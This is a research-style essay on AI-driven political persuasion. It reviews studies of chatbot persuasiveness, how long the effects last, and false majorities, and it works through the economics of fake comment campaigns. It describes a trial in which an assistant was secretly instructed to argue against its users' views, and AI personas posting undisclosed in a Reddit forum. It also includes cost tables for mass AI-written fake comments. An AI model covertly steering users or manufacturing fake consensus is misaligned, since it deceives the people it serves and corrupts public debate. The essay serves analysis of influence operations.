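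Telling readers that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to weaken it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some messages were labeled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. The messages moved opinion by almost ten points, and the label made no difference, although most people believed it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from AI rather than a person.

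Labels of this kind might even help an operator, because they show readers how the text was produced but not who paid for it. A reader who learned that a foreign ministry had commissioned the farmers' posts might react very differently.

### Conversation

Unlike a post, a chatbot that argues with one person can answer objections and keep supplying new arguments for as long as the person keeps replying.

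In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Some participants read a 200-word message instead. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a message from the same model in one comparison and 52% more persuasive in another. Conversations shifted opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for messages.

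Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective instruction, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the person's own moral values were less effective. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, the use of AI that many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

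The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But instructing a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. The errors looked like a by-product of saying so much.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were much larger, so they could detect a three-point difference that a smaller study might miss.

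Effects also shrink when people already have firm views. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. That is still more than campaign advertisements usually achieve. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

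### AI against debating champions

Campaigns have always been able to hire people to argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and several kinds of human persuader could change people's views on British policy in text chats. Those people didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

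| Persuader | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

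The AI was more persuasive because it produced more text. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

A 50-word comment lacks the advantage that let AI beat the debaters, so the experiment is poor evidence that AI-written comments persuade better than human ones. To get that advantage, an operator would need to keep people in a private conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in this experiment. Participants also hardly noticed inaccurate claims, and their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was false.

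AI also increased donations to charity. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

### How long the change lasts

Much of the effect disappears within weeks.

| What people experienced | Time before the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
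|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o about a British political issue | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Conversation with newer models, in the debater experiments | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader, in the same experiments | 5 to 10 months | 5%, too little to distinguish from zero |

In the debater experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect kept fading at the first month's rate, only about 1% of it would be left after five months. The comparison involves different models and participants, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they did not detect higher donations from people who had talked to the AI than from the control group.

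A short-lived effect is enough for a campaign that reaches people in the last week before a vote, but a state that wants to change a country's attitudes permanently would have to keep paying for its campaign.

Doubt may be easier to create than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preprint, reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days. Conversations meant to make people more confident did not work. If these results hold more widely, they could help propagandists who, as Woolley argues, often aim for apathy or discontent.

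### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

All these experiments showed people the message and asked them to engage with it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the assistant argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, people in one of these two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

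| | Eight covert weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Likely range for that vote | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is very small. The shift was statistically significant on the three-question scale but not on the vote alone.

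The assistant seldom brought up basic income, but that explains only part of the gap. It raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Among those who answered the final survey, the covert instructions raised the share who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those additional people had changed as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.36 × 0.51), but the actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

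The covert arguments were also weak. A couple of sentences in an answer about household budgets can't persuade as well as a whole conversation about basic income. Repetition didn't help much either. The people whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more than the others' did.

Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the last day before the survey, the estimated effect on those who received one was 0.14 standard deviations, double the average but still well below the open conversation's 0.36. Those people weren't a random group, so this is only weak evidence that forgetting played a part.

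The assistant did change opinions when people discussed the relevant subject with it. In a side experiment, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly instructed to be positive. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Even with the restrained version, users in the covert group rated the assistant as more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more users at first and then lose more of them.

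Few influence operations control a popular chatbot, but a post in a feed resembles the covert arguments in that it is short, unrequested and surrounded by things the reader cares about more. Mass-produced posts should therefore have effects closer to 1 point than to 21. An operation whose fake personas draw people into long private chats could have a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations have started using AI for such chats, but holding a stranger's attention for 14 minutes is much harder than publishing a post.

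### Two trials of political advertising

Advertising trials test messages among everything else that people see in a real election. They mostly find effects of less than a point.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million programme of social media advertising against Donald Trump in 2020. The programme ran for eight months in five closely fought states and targeted voters who followed politics little and seemed open to persuasion. Compared with a control group, it had no detectable effect on turnout on average. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the fall was within the margin of error.

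The programme cost at least $4.45 per person, over 20 times what the treaty campaign spends per person reached. Its effects were much stronger on early voting than on election-day voting, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, which corrects five details but leaves the conclusions unchanged. The trial measured turnout, so it can't show how many people switched candidates.

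In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) instead worked with Meta to remove all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the last six weeks before the same election. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The average Facebook user in the control group saw political advertisements 132 times in those weeks.

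Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. The results rule out a change of more than 0.024 standard deviations in how favourably people saw Trump. That limit is below the 0.034 by which the covert chatbot shifted views on basic income, but views on a sitting president are much harder to change.

This is a weaker test of persuasion than it first appears, because the campaigns weren't mainly trying to change minds. Allcott and colleagues found that 46% of the presidential advertisements people saw asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. Most of the advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer than people who had already decided. Campaigns have a reason to target supporters, who are often cheaper to reach in ad auctions. The results also cover only the end of a heavily publicised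 race, when most people had made up their minds.

### Russian posts in 2016

Public records on the Internet Research Agency cover its costs and reach but not its effect on opinion. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, come closest to measuring that effect. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed.

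The Russian posts reached few people they were likely to persuade. One percent of users accounted for 70% of potential views, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents, and most of them presumably already preferred Trump. In the last month, users received an average of four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the typical user received no Russian posts.

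The study found no link between how many of the posts people received and changes in their opinions on the issues or their votes. The best estimate is that exposure lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

Comparing the top of that range, 0.78 points, directly with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin would overstate the posts' possible effect, because only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the posts gained Trump 0.78 points among Twitter users and nothing elsewhere, he would have gained about 0.16 points across all voters. Even if all those voters had switched from Hillary Clinton, so that each counted twice in the margin, it would have moved by about 0.33 points, less than half of what Clinton needed in Wisconsin. That is more than Trump's lead in Michigan, about 0.2 points, but winning Michigan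 alone would not have made Clinton president.

The study did not assign the posts at random, so people who received them may have differed from those who didn't in ways the survey missed. It also leaves out Facebook, Instagram and the leaks of hacked emails. A campaign can also have an effect without persuading anyone directly, for instance if the argument about foreign interference makes people trust elections less.

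### Why a feed is harder than a survey

A 200-word message moved opinion by almost six points in a survey, but months of real advertising usually move it by less than one point. The survey setting helps explain the difference.

Survey participants have agreed to read a message and answer questions about it immediately afterward, while someone scrolling through a feed may not read it and will see many other posts before voting. The people most likely to stop and read a partisan post often agree with it already, as the Russian posts' audience shows. Researchers can also choose unfamiliar subjects for their surveys, while real campaigns usually concern issues people have argued about for years. Most surveys show the message alone, without the likes and comments that might make it seem popular or foolish.

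Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. That can't fully explain AI's effect, because part of the effect was still measurable up to ten months later, when participants had less reason to please the researchers.

The survey results still measure how a message affects someone who reads it, which is useful for comparing AI with human writers or one model with another. But it is a mistake to multiply a survey effect by the number of views. The treaty campaign reached 500,000 people. An effect of 5.77 points would mean that almost 29,000 of them changed their opinions, while the 0.2 points from the start of this section would mean that 1,000 did.

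### Small effects in close votes

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Suppose one million people vote on the treaty and the campaign persuades those 1,000 to switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 2,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. The campaign changes the result only if the margin would otherwise have been smaller than that. Some votes are that close, but the ministry can't know in advance which ones, and supporters of the treaty will be campaigning too.

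Small effects can also be worth buying if they are cheap. According to a Cato Institute research brief based on the study that removed political advertisements, an extra $1,000 of Facebook and Instagram advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes. Earlier research estimated that $1,000 of television advertising gained about six. The true number for Facebook and Instagram could be zero, but a party that would otherwise spend the money on television might reasonably take the chance.

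Most experiments also cannot rule out an effect of this size. By the rule of thumb for comparing two advertisements, detecting a change from 50% to 50.2% takes about a million people in each group. Detailed surveys beforehand can reduce that number, but the trial with two million voters is one of very few that come close to being large enough. A campaign could therefore swing a very close vote without researchers being able to prove it, and an ineffective campaign could claim success.

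## Whether a false majority changes minds

The ministry in the treaty campaign pays for 100 invented farmers because it expects their number to persuade people. A reader may find every one of their posts unconvincing and still conclude that farmers hate the treaty. A proper test of this effect has to change how many people seem to agree while keeping the arguments the same, and few experiments do that.

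A false majority can affect a reader in at least five ways:

| Route | What might happen to someone who supports the treaty |
|---|---|
| Taking popularity as evidence | Decides that so many farmers can't all be wrong |
| Wanting to conform | Claims to oppose it, to fit in, without being convinced |
| Misjudging what others think | Still supports it but believes most voters don't |
| Falling silent | Still supports it but stops saying so |
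| Believing what is repeated | Accepts a claim about it because the claim has become familiar |

In the middle three cases, the reader's own view of the treaty hasn't changed. The ministry may still benefit, because politicians and journalists react to what the public seems to want.

Treating popularity as evidence is sensible if people have made up their minds independently. Suppose a reader thinks the treaty is as likely as not to hurt farmers, and that any one farmer judges this correctly 60% of the time. If one farmer thinks it will hurt, the odds that it will are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If ten independent farmers all think so, the odds are

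1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

and the reader should be 98% sure. But if the ministry wrote all ten posts and would have written them whatever the truth, they are worth nothing and the odds should stay even.

### Downloads and upvotes

The classic evidence on displayed popularity comes from *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The study used a website where 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

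Different songs did well in different worlds, which would not have happened if quality alone decided what people downloaded. The gap between hits and failures was also wider than among visitors who saw no counts. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still mattered, in that the songs people liked best without seeing any counts rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

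Those download counts were real, but *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up, tested false ones on 12,207 people by turning the popularity ranking upside down. Most songs then became as popular or unpopular as the false ranking indicated, though the very best songs eventually recovered. Downloading a free song takes no commitment, so false popularity probably has less influence on a political view that someone has held for years.

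A 2013 experiment by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor covered 101,281 comments on a real news-sharing site over five months. The researchers gave some new comments one false upvote, gave others one false downvote and left the rest alone. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it too. This is a relative increase, so a 5% chance of an upvote would become 6.6%. Falsely upvoted comments also ended with ratings 25% higher on average, equivalent to five points instead of four.

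False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other users corrected them with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out. False upvotes had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news, and nobody has explained why.

More votes could mean only that the false upvote drew attention to a comment, or attracted people who upvote everything. To check this, the researchers followed the same users over time. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that the false votes did draw more voters, but there was little sign that they drew a different kind of voter, and the same groups of people became more likely to vote up. At least part of the effect was therefore a change of opinion about whether a comment deserved a point. The experiment can't show whether anyone changed their mind about the comment's subject.

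### Two comments under a news story

In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (2020), a German-led team, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, tested opinions on the subject itself. They showed 2,353 people imitation Facebook previews of news stories about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal, interference in the 2016 American election and the use of poison gas in Syria. Under each story, two invented users commented that they doubted Russia or, in the Syrian case, the Syrian government was responsible.

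The comments shifted readers' opinions in the intended direction and made them less certain. In *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl found that just a few such comments also changed what readers thought the public believed.

That second result is better evidence that a false majority influences readers, because those who concluded that the public doubted Russia's guilt were treating two strangers as a sample of the population. Readers who began to doubt it themselves may have been responding to the arguments in the comments rather than to the number of people who seemed to agree.

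The team also tried three kinds of warning, which participants saw before the comments:

- a general warning that someone might try to manipulate them
- a warning that also refuted arguments the comments didn't use
- a warning that refuted the exact arguments in the comments

Only the last one protected people, and its effect was gone after two weeks, according to EU vs Disinfo, an EU project against Russian disinformation. Cheap text makes this protection harder to provide. An operator can have a model write a new argument for a fraction of a cent, while whoever writes the warnings has to predict that argument, refute it and get the refutation to readers within about two weeks of the comments.

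### Outnumbered by AI agents

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the length of lines after hearing a group give the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of conformity in language models, cites a 1990 experiment in which human conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the person's own group. This helps explain why the ministry invents local farmers rather than foreign economists.

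*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) cites human studies showing that even one person who challenges the majority can greatly reduce the pressure to conform. A campaign would therefore have to drown out or remove nearly all the real farmers who like the treaty, which is much harder than outnumbering them.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 British and American adults into group chats with three AI agents. Each person gave an opinion on a scale from −50 to +50, chatted for four rounds and repeated the rating along the way. The number of agents who disagreed with the person depended on the group:

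| Group | Agents disagreeing in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Total | Result on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | Opinions changed fastest and most |
| Gradual switch | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 7 | Smaller change, but confidence rose late and stayed up |
| Minority | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Smallest and slowest change |

Opinions moved about 7 points less on questions of value, such as policy preferences, than on factual questions, and the differences between the groups were less consistent. This fits the idea that people treat agreement as evidence, since other people's opinions are a better guide to facts than to one's own values. It suggests that the farmers would do better to claim that the treaty will close local dairies than to call it unfair.

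The design doesn't fully separate the effect of being outnumbered from the effect of reading more arguments. People in the majority group faced three times as many rounds of disagreement as those in the minority group, and presumably read more arguments against their view. The extra arguments could matter, because in the debating experiments described earlier, AI's advantage over people came largely from how much it wrote.

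When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordination and held their original view more firmly. Fake accounts that all make the same point could therefore reduce support for the ministry among readers who notice.

A larger share of AI participants doesn't always bring more agreement. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had mixed groups of people and AI agents describe an abstract shape in random pairs for 40 rounds. Agreement is measured by how similar the final descriptions were:

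| Share of AI agents | Agreement compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

People at first resisted descriptions they thought came from AI, then gave in as those descriptions became the norm. When AI agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 61% of the final vocabulary but also disrupted the group's agreement. When they made up three quarters, they determined how everybody described the shape.

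People have no political feelings about an abstract shape, and the game gave them a reason to match their partners, which a comment section doesn't. The smallest share was also only three agents. Still, the middle of the table suggests that a fake crowd can be useful to a propagandist without winning people over. If the goal is to stop an online community from agreeing on anything, fake accounts making up a third of its members might be enough.

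Researchers have also run AI accounts in a real political forum without telling its users. The forum was ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people invite others to argue with them, and its moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the persuasive tactics in 1,532 of the AI-written comments. The experiment shows that AI personas can take part in a forum whose members are there to scrutinise arguments. But it was about persuasion by individual comments, so it provides little evidence about false majorities.

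### Silence and repetition

In 1974 the German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published her theory of the spiral of silence, which holds that people keep quiet when they think they are outnumbered. If supporters of the treaty stop posting, the false majority gradually becomes a real one, at least among the people who still post. None of the experiments above measured this. The best evidence from real operations concerns individuals, such as the Chinese dissidents whom operators claimed to have harassed into posting less. Fear of abuse is a simpler explanation for why they would post less than a mistaken belief about public opinion.

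The effects of repetition are harder to attribute to a crowd, because one account can repeat a claim as easily as ten can. Lee and Lee warn of "trust laundering", where people come to trust a claim because several agents repeat it, but didn't measure it. The eight-week chatbot trial is weak evidence against a large effect from repetition, since people who received more than twice as many covert arguments as others didn't change their opinions any more than the others did.

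### How few comments make a majority

Most readers never comment, so a small number of fake accounts can look like a large share of the public. Suppose 5,000 people read an article about the treaty and 2% of them comment, once each:

5,000 × 0.02 = 100 real comments

The ministry needs 101 fake comments to outnumber the 100 real ones, but fewer to reverse the apparent balance of opinion. If 70 of the real comments support the treaty and 30 oppose it, adding 41 fake comments against it produces a majority of 71 to 70 against.

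| Readers | Real comments | Fake comments to outnumber them | Fake comments to reverse a 70–30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 101 | 41 |
| 500,000 | 10,000 | 10,001 | 4,001 |

Six accounts making 20 posts a day each could post all 101 comments in one day, but a reader who looked at the names would see six people. To look like 101 people, the ministry needs 101 accounts. Together they cost about $10 at the average price for Facebook or X, and AI-written text that nobody reviews adds about 24 cents.

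The table applies to people who read or count every comment. Most readers of a long thread see only the first few, so the order matters more than the total. If ten comments are visible, six fake ones are a majority of what readers see, even if there are thousands more below. An operator could try to buy likes to move those six to the top, but other commenters compete for the same places, and some have friends and followers who vote.

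A false majority therefore costs least to create where few real people comment. In a thread about a village bypass, five invented residents can reverse the apparent majority, and there may be no opinion poll to check them against. But a small audience also limits how many people can be persuaded. If a fifth of the 5,000 readers look at the comments and the false majority changes one mind in a hundred (both invented figures), the ministry gains ten people, which could decide a parish vote but would be negligible in a national one.

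Official consultations are more exposed to false majorities, because officials have to open the submissions and the number of comments on each side can influence policy. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Language models make fake comments harder to spot, since each can be worded differently. An agency can protect itself by weighing the arguments and ignoring the count, as consultations are usually supposed to do.

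Some operators have aimed false crowds at very small audiences. The Chinese user who asked ChatGPT for help against Sanae Takaichi proposed using fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents to send complaints to Japanese politicians. A few dozen emails might look like widespread anger to one politician's office. In June 2026, OpenAI described what appeared to be a new tactic, in which operators used invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a single influencer who already had an audience and criticised the United States.

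### "Trolling Stone"

The campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, shows how a false majority can fail. OpenAI named it "Trolling Stone". In October 2025 its operators set up Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and filled them with short general news articles and articles defending Rudnev. The operation's own accounts, which had orders to post 20 times a day, then commented mostly under those articles.

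The pages typically had a few hundred followers. If 300 people had read an article and 2% had commented, seven fake comments would have outnumbered the real ones, and a single account could have written them in a morning. The operators could have created a majority on any page they chose, but few people would have seen it. Typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions, some of which may have come from the operation itself. OpenAI concluded that the activity seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than to achieve it.

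That makes more sense if the comments were really meant for the client. The instructions demanded daily progress reports, and a page full of comments would look good in those reports.

The main exception was an attack on the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". The operation's accounts complained about this under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts, which had real readers. But the posts were about music, so the complaints were obviously off topic and reaching those readers did not help. Under a picture of the singer Santiago Motorizado, one user answered a comment about Rudnev with "eh????".

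### The warning about AI swarms

Operators of the "Trolling Stone" kind still have to give orders, set quotas and read reports. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of operations that would need very little of this. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content
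- adapt at once to how people and platforms respond
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms.

An AI swarm could place its personas in many separate communities, learn how each one talks and introduce the same idea in all of them. People who saw the idea come up among both their friends and their opponents might take it for common sense. Daniel Thilo Schroeder calls this danger "synthetic consensus", or "the illusion that everyone agrees, engineered at scale", in UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026).

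Schroeder and colleagues worry most about the loss of independence. The average of many people's guesses can beat an expert's, but only if the guesses are independent. Real people who repeat a swarm's opinion make the problem worse because they add their own names to it.

Part of faking a majority is already possible. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) had GPT-4 imitate Reddit users discussing the 2016 American election. People couldn't tell its comments from real ones by reading them, and it produced agreement more easily than dissent, which would suit a fake majority. However, a statistical analysis of the comments' meaning clearly separated the real from the artificial, so platforms may still be able to detect them.

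Sceptics reply that such warnings have a poor record. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* gives their reasons, including how hard it is to persuade people in large numbers, or even to reach the intended audience. Brookings' *Are concerns about digital disinformation and elections overblown?* describes AI-made fake engagement as sloppy and unlikely to shift public opinion.

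The swarm researchers acknowledge that the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but they attribute this to human operators being slow and expensive. CXOTalk's *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation*, an interview with Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, describes past operations as an unreliable guide to the current risk because swarms have a different structure.

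That reply is partly fair. Models were much weaker during the 2024 elections, and the failure of an old kind of operation doesn't rule out the success of a new one. But the Russian posts failed at least partly because they mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and faster writing doesn't fix that. A swarm would have to gain acceptance in communities that disagree with its message.

The claim that swarms could improve themselves by running millions of small tests has the same problem. At the 12,000 views per version calculated earlier for advertisements, a million tests with two versions each would take 24 billion views. More efficient methods need fewer views, and replies in a small group may be much more common than responses to advertisements, but any test needs an audience, and most fake accounts don't have one.

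As of October 2026, the parts of an AI swarm exist but its wide use is unproven, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which studies the risk in Africa. The paper distinguishes true swarms from coordinated personas that people still direct. "Trolling Stone" and the Chinese state campaign, which has hundreds of staff, both used directed personas. The sceptics are right about the operations that investigators have caught, and the swarm researchers themselves call the harms they describe conditional. A swarm whose personas drew sustained replies from thousands of strangers would be strong evidence for the researchers' warning.

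### Real people taken for bots

Fear of false majorities can do harm even where there are none. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people can discredit a genuine critic by calling them a bot, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust. An apparently fake X account that OpenAI connected to the anti-Takaichi campaign had earlier attacked two real critics, the Chinese dissident Li Ying and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. It accused them of being foreign spies and presented them as fake, using a Taiwanese slang term for paid online commentators in one image.

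A little suspicion can destroy a great deal of evidence. Ten independent farmers made the reader 98% sure that the treaty would hurt them. Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 1% chance that one operator wrote all ten posts. Even if the treaty is harmful, ten farmers who are each right 60% of the time would all say so only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), whereas a fake crowd always agrees. The odds become

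(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰) ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 1.6 to 1

and the reader should be only 61% sure. Few people calculate like this, and real farmers who discuss the treaty with each other would agree more often, which makes their agreement less suspicious but also less informative. The general point survives: once fake crowds are possible, a real one that agrees completely loses much of its value as evidence.

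Automatic detection can make the problem worse. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to be from a swarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. In the small thread with 100 real commenters and 101 fake ones, it flags about 91 fakes and 5 real people, which is useful. In a protest with 10,000 real commenters and 100 fakes, it flags 90 fakes and 500 real people, so about 85% of its labels are wrong. Real protests can also look coordinated, because many people start posting about the same thing at once.

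Readers who stop trusting strangers may rely on follower counts, verification badges and fame instead, and ranking algorithms may do the same. Celebrities and politicians would then be heard more and ordinary people less. Schroeder and colleagues see a possible benefit if readers shift their trust to accountable journalism, but a real farmer with 40 followers would still be heard less.

An investigator who exposes the ministry's 100 accounts can reduce this harm by listing them and estimating how many other people hold the same view. Otherwise the treaty's supporters can dismiss every farmer who opposes it as an invention of the ministry, including those who complained before the campaign began.

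## How much cheaper the whole campaign becomes

Text accounted for $20,000 of the treaty campaign's original $100,000, so free text could never save the ministry more than 20%. The same kind of limit applies to any campaign. If text is a share *s* of the budget and its price falls by a fraction *c*, then

saving on the whole campaign = s × c

and the saving can't exceed *s*, however cheap the text becomes. An operator who spends the saving on more of the same gets 1 ÷ (1 − s × c) times as much campaign for the original sum. For the ministry, free text would buy a campaign 1.25 times as large.

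This holds only if other costs stay the same. The operator spends less on design if the model also draws cartoons, but may have to pay for replacement accounts after a ban.

### An advertising campaign and a comment campaign

Two model campaigns show how widely *s* can vary. The advertising campaign buys 15.2 million showings for $48,000, the figures in Doppelganger's screenshots for mid-2022. It uses 500 different texts, each written by a person at Musser's mean price of 44 cents. The comment campaign buys a million comments at the same price per text and posts them from 50,000 bulk accounts, which cost 10 cents each and last for 20 posts. Neither campaign has any other costs.

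| | Advertising campaign | Comment campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Text, written by hand | $220 | $440,000 |
| Advertising or accounts | $48,000 | $5,000 |
| Total, written by hand | $48,220 | $445,000 |
| Total, AI drafts and a person reviews | $48,060 | $126,000 |
| Total, AI without review | $48,001 | $7,400 |
| Largest saving | 0.5% | 98% |

The last two totals use 2023 token prices. Cheaper tokens since then make little difference, because accounts already make up two-thirds of the $7,400.

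AI-written text saves the advertising campaign almost nothing, because most of its budget buys 15.2 million showings. It saves the comment campaign nearly all of its cost, but that campaign has no guaranteed audience. Reach is expensive, so text can make up most of a budget only if the operator buys very little reach.

The saving is still worth something. The advertising campaign pays $3.17 per thousand showings. To match that price, a handwritten comment would need 140 views, a reviewed AI comment 40, and an unreviewed one between two and three. A comment under a popular post could easily get that many, but the most-watched video in the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi had only four views.

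### Changing the assumptions

The comment campaign is still cheaper with AI under most changes to its assumed costs. Each row below changes one assumption, and the AI column excludes the cost of review unless stated.

| Change to the comment campaign | By hand | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $445,000 | $7,400 | 98% |
| Handwritten comments cost 6 cents, Musser's lowest price | $65,000 | $7,400 | 89% |
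| A person reviews the AI's drafts | $445,000 | $126,000 | 72% |
| Each account lasts for one post | $540,000 | $102,400 | 81% |
| Managers, technicians and an office cost $100,000 | $545,000 | $107,400 | 80% |
| $50 personas that last a month | $550,000 | $112,400 | 80% |
| $50 personas that last a day | $2.97 million | $2.53 million | 15% |

The saving is small only in the last row, where a platform removes $50 personas within a day and accounts take up 85% of the handwritten budget. Few operators would keep buying personas under those conditions. Most would go back to bulk accounts, which readers find less believable.

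For the advertising campaign, pictures and translation cost far more than the wording. If each of the 500 advertisements also needs a $20 cartoon and a $10 translation, the total rises to $63,220. A model that writes, draws and translates for almost nothing saves 24% of that, and the other 76% still goes to the platform.

### The price of a changed opinion

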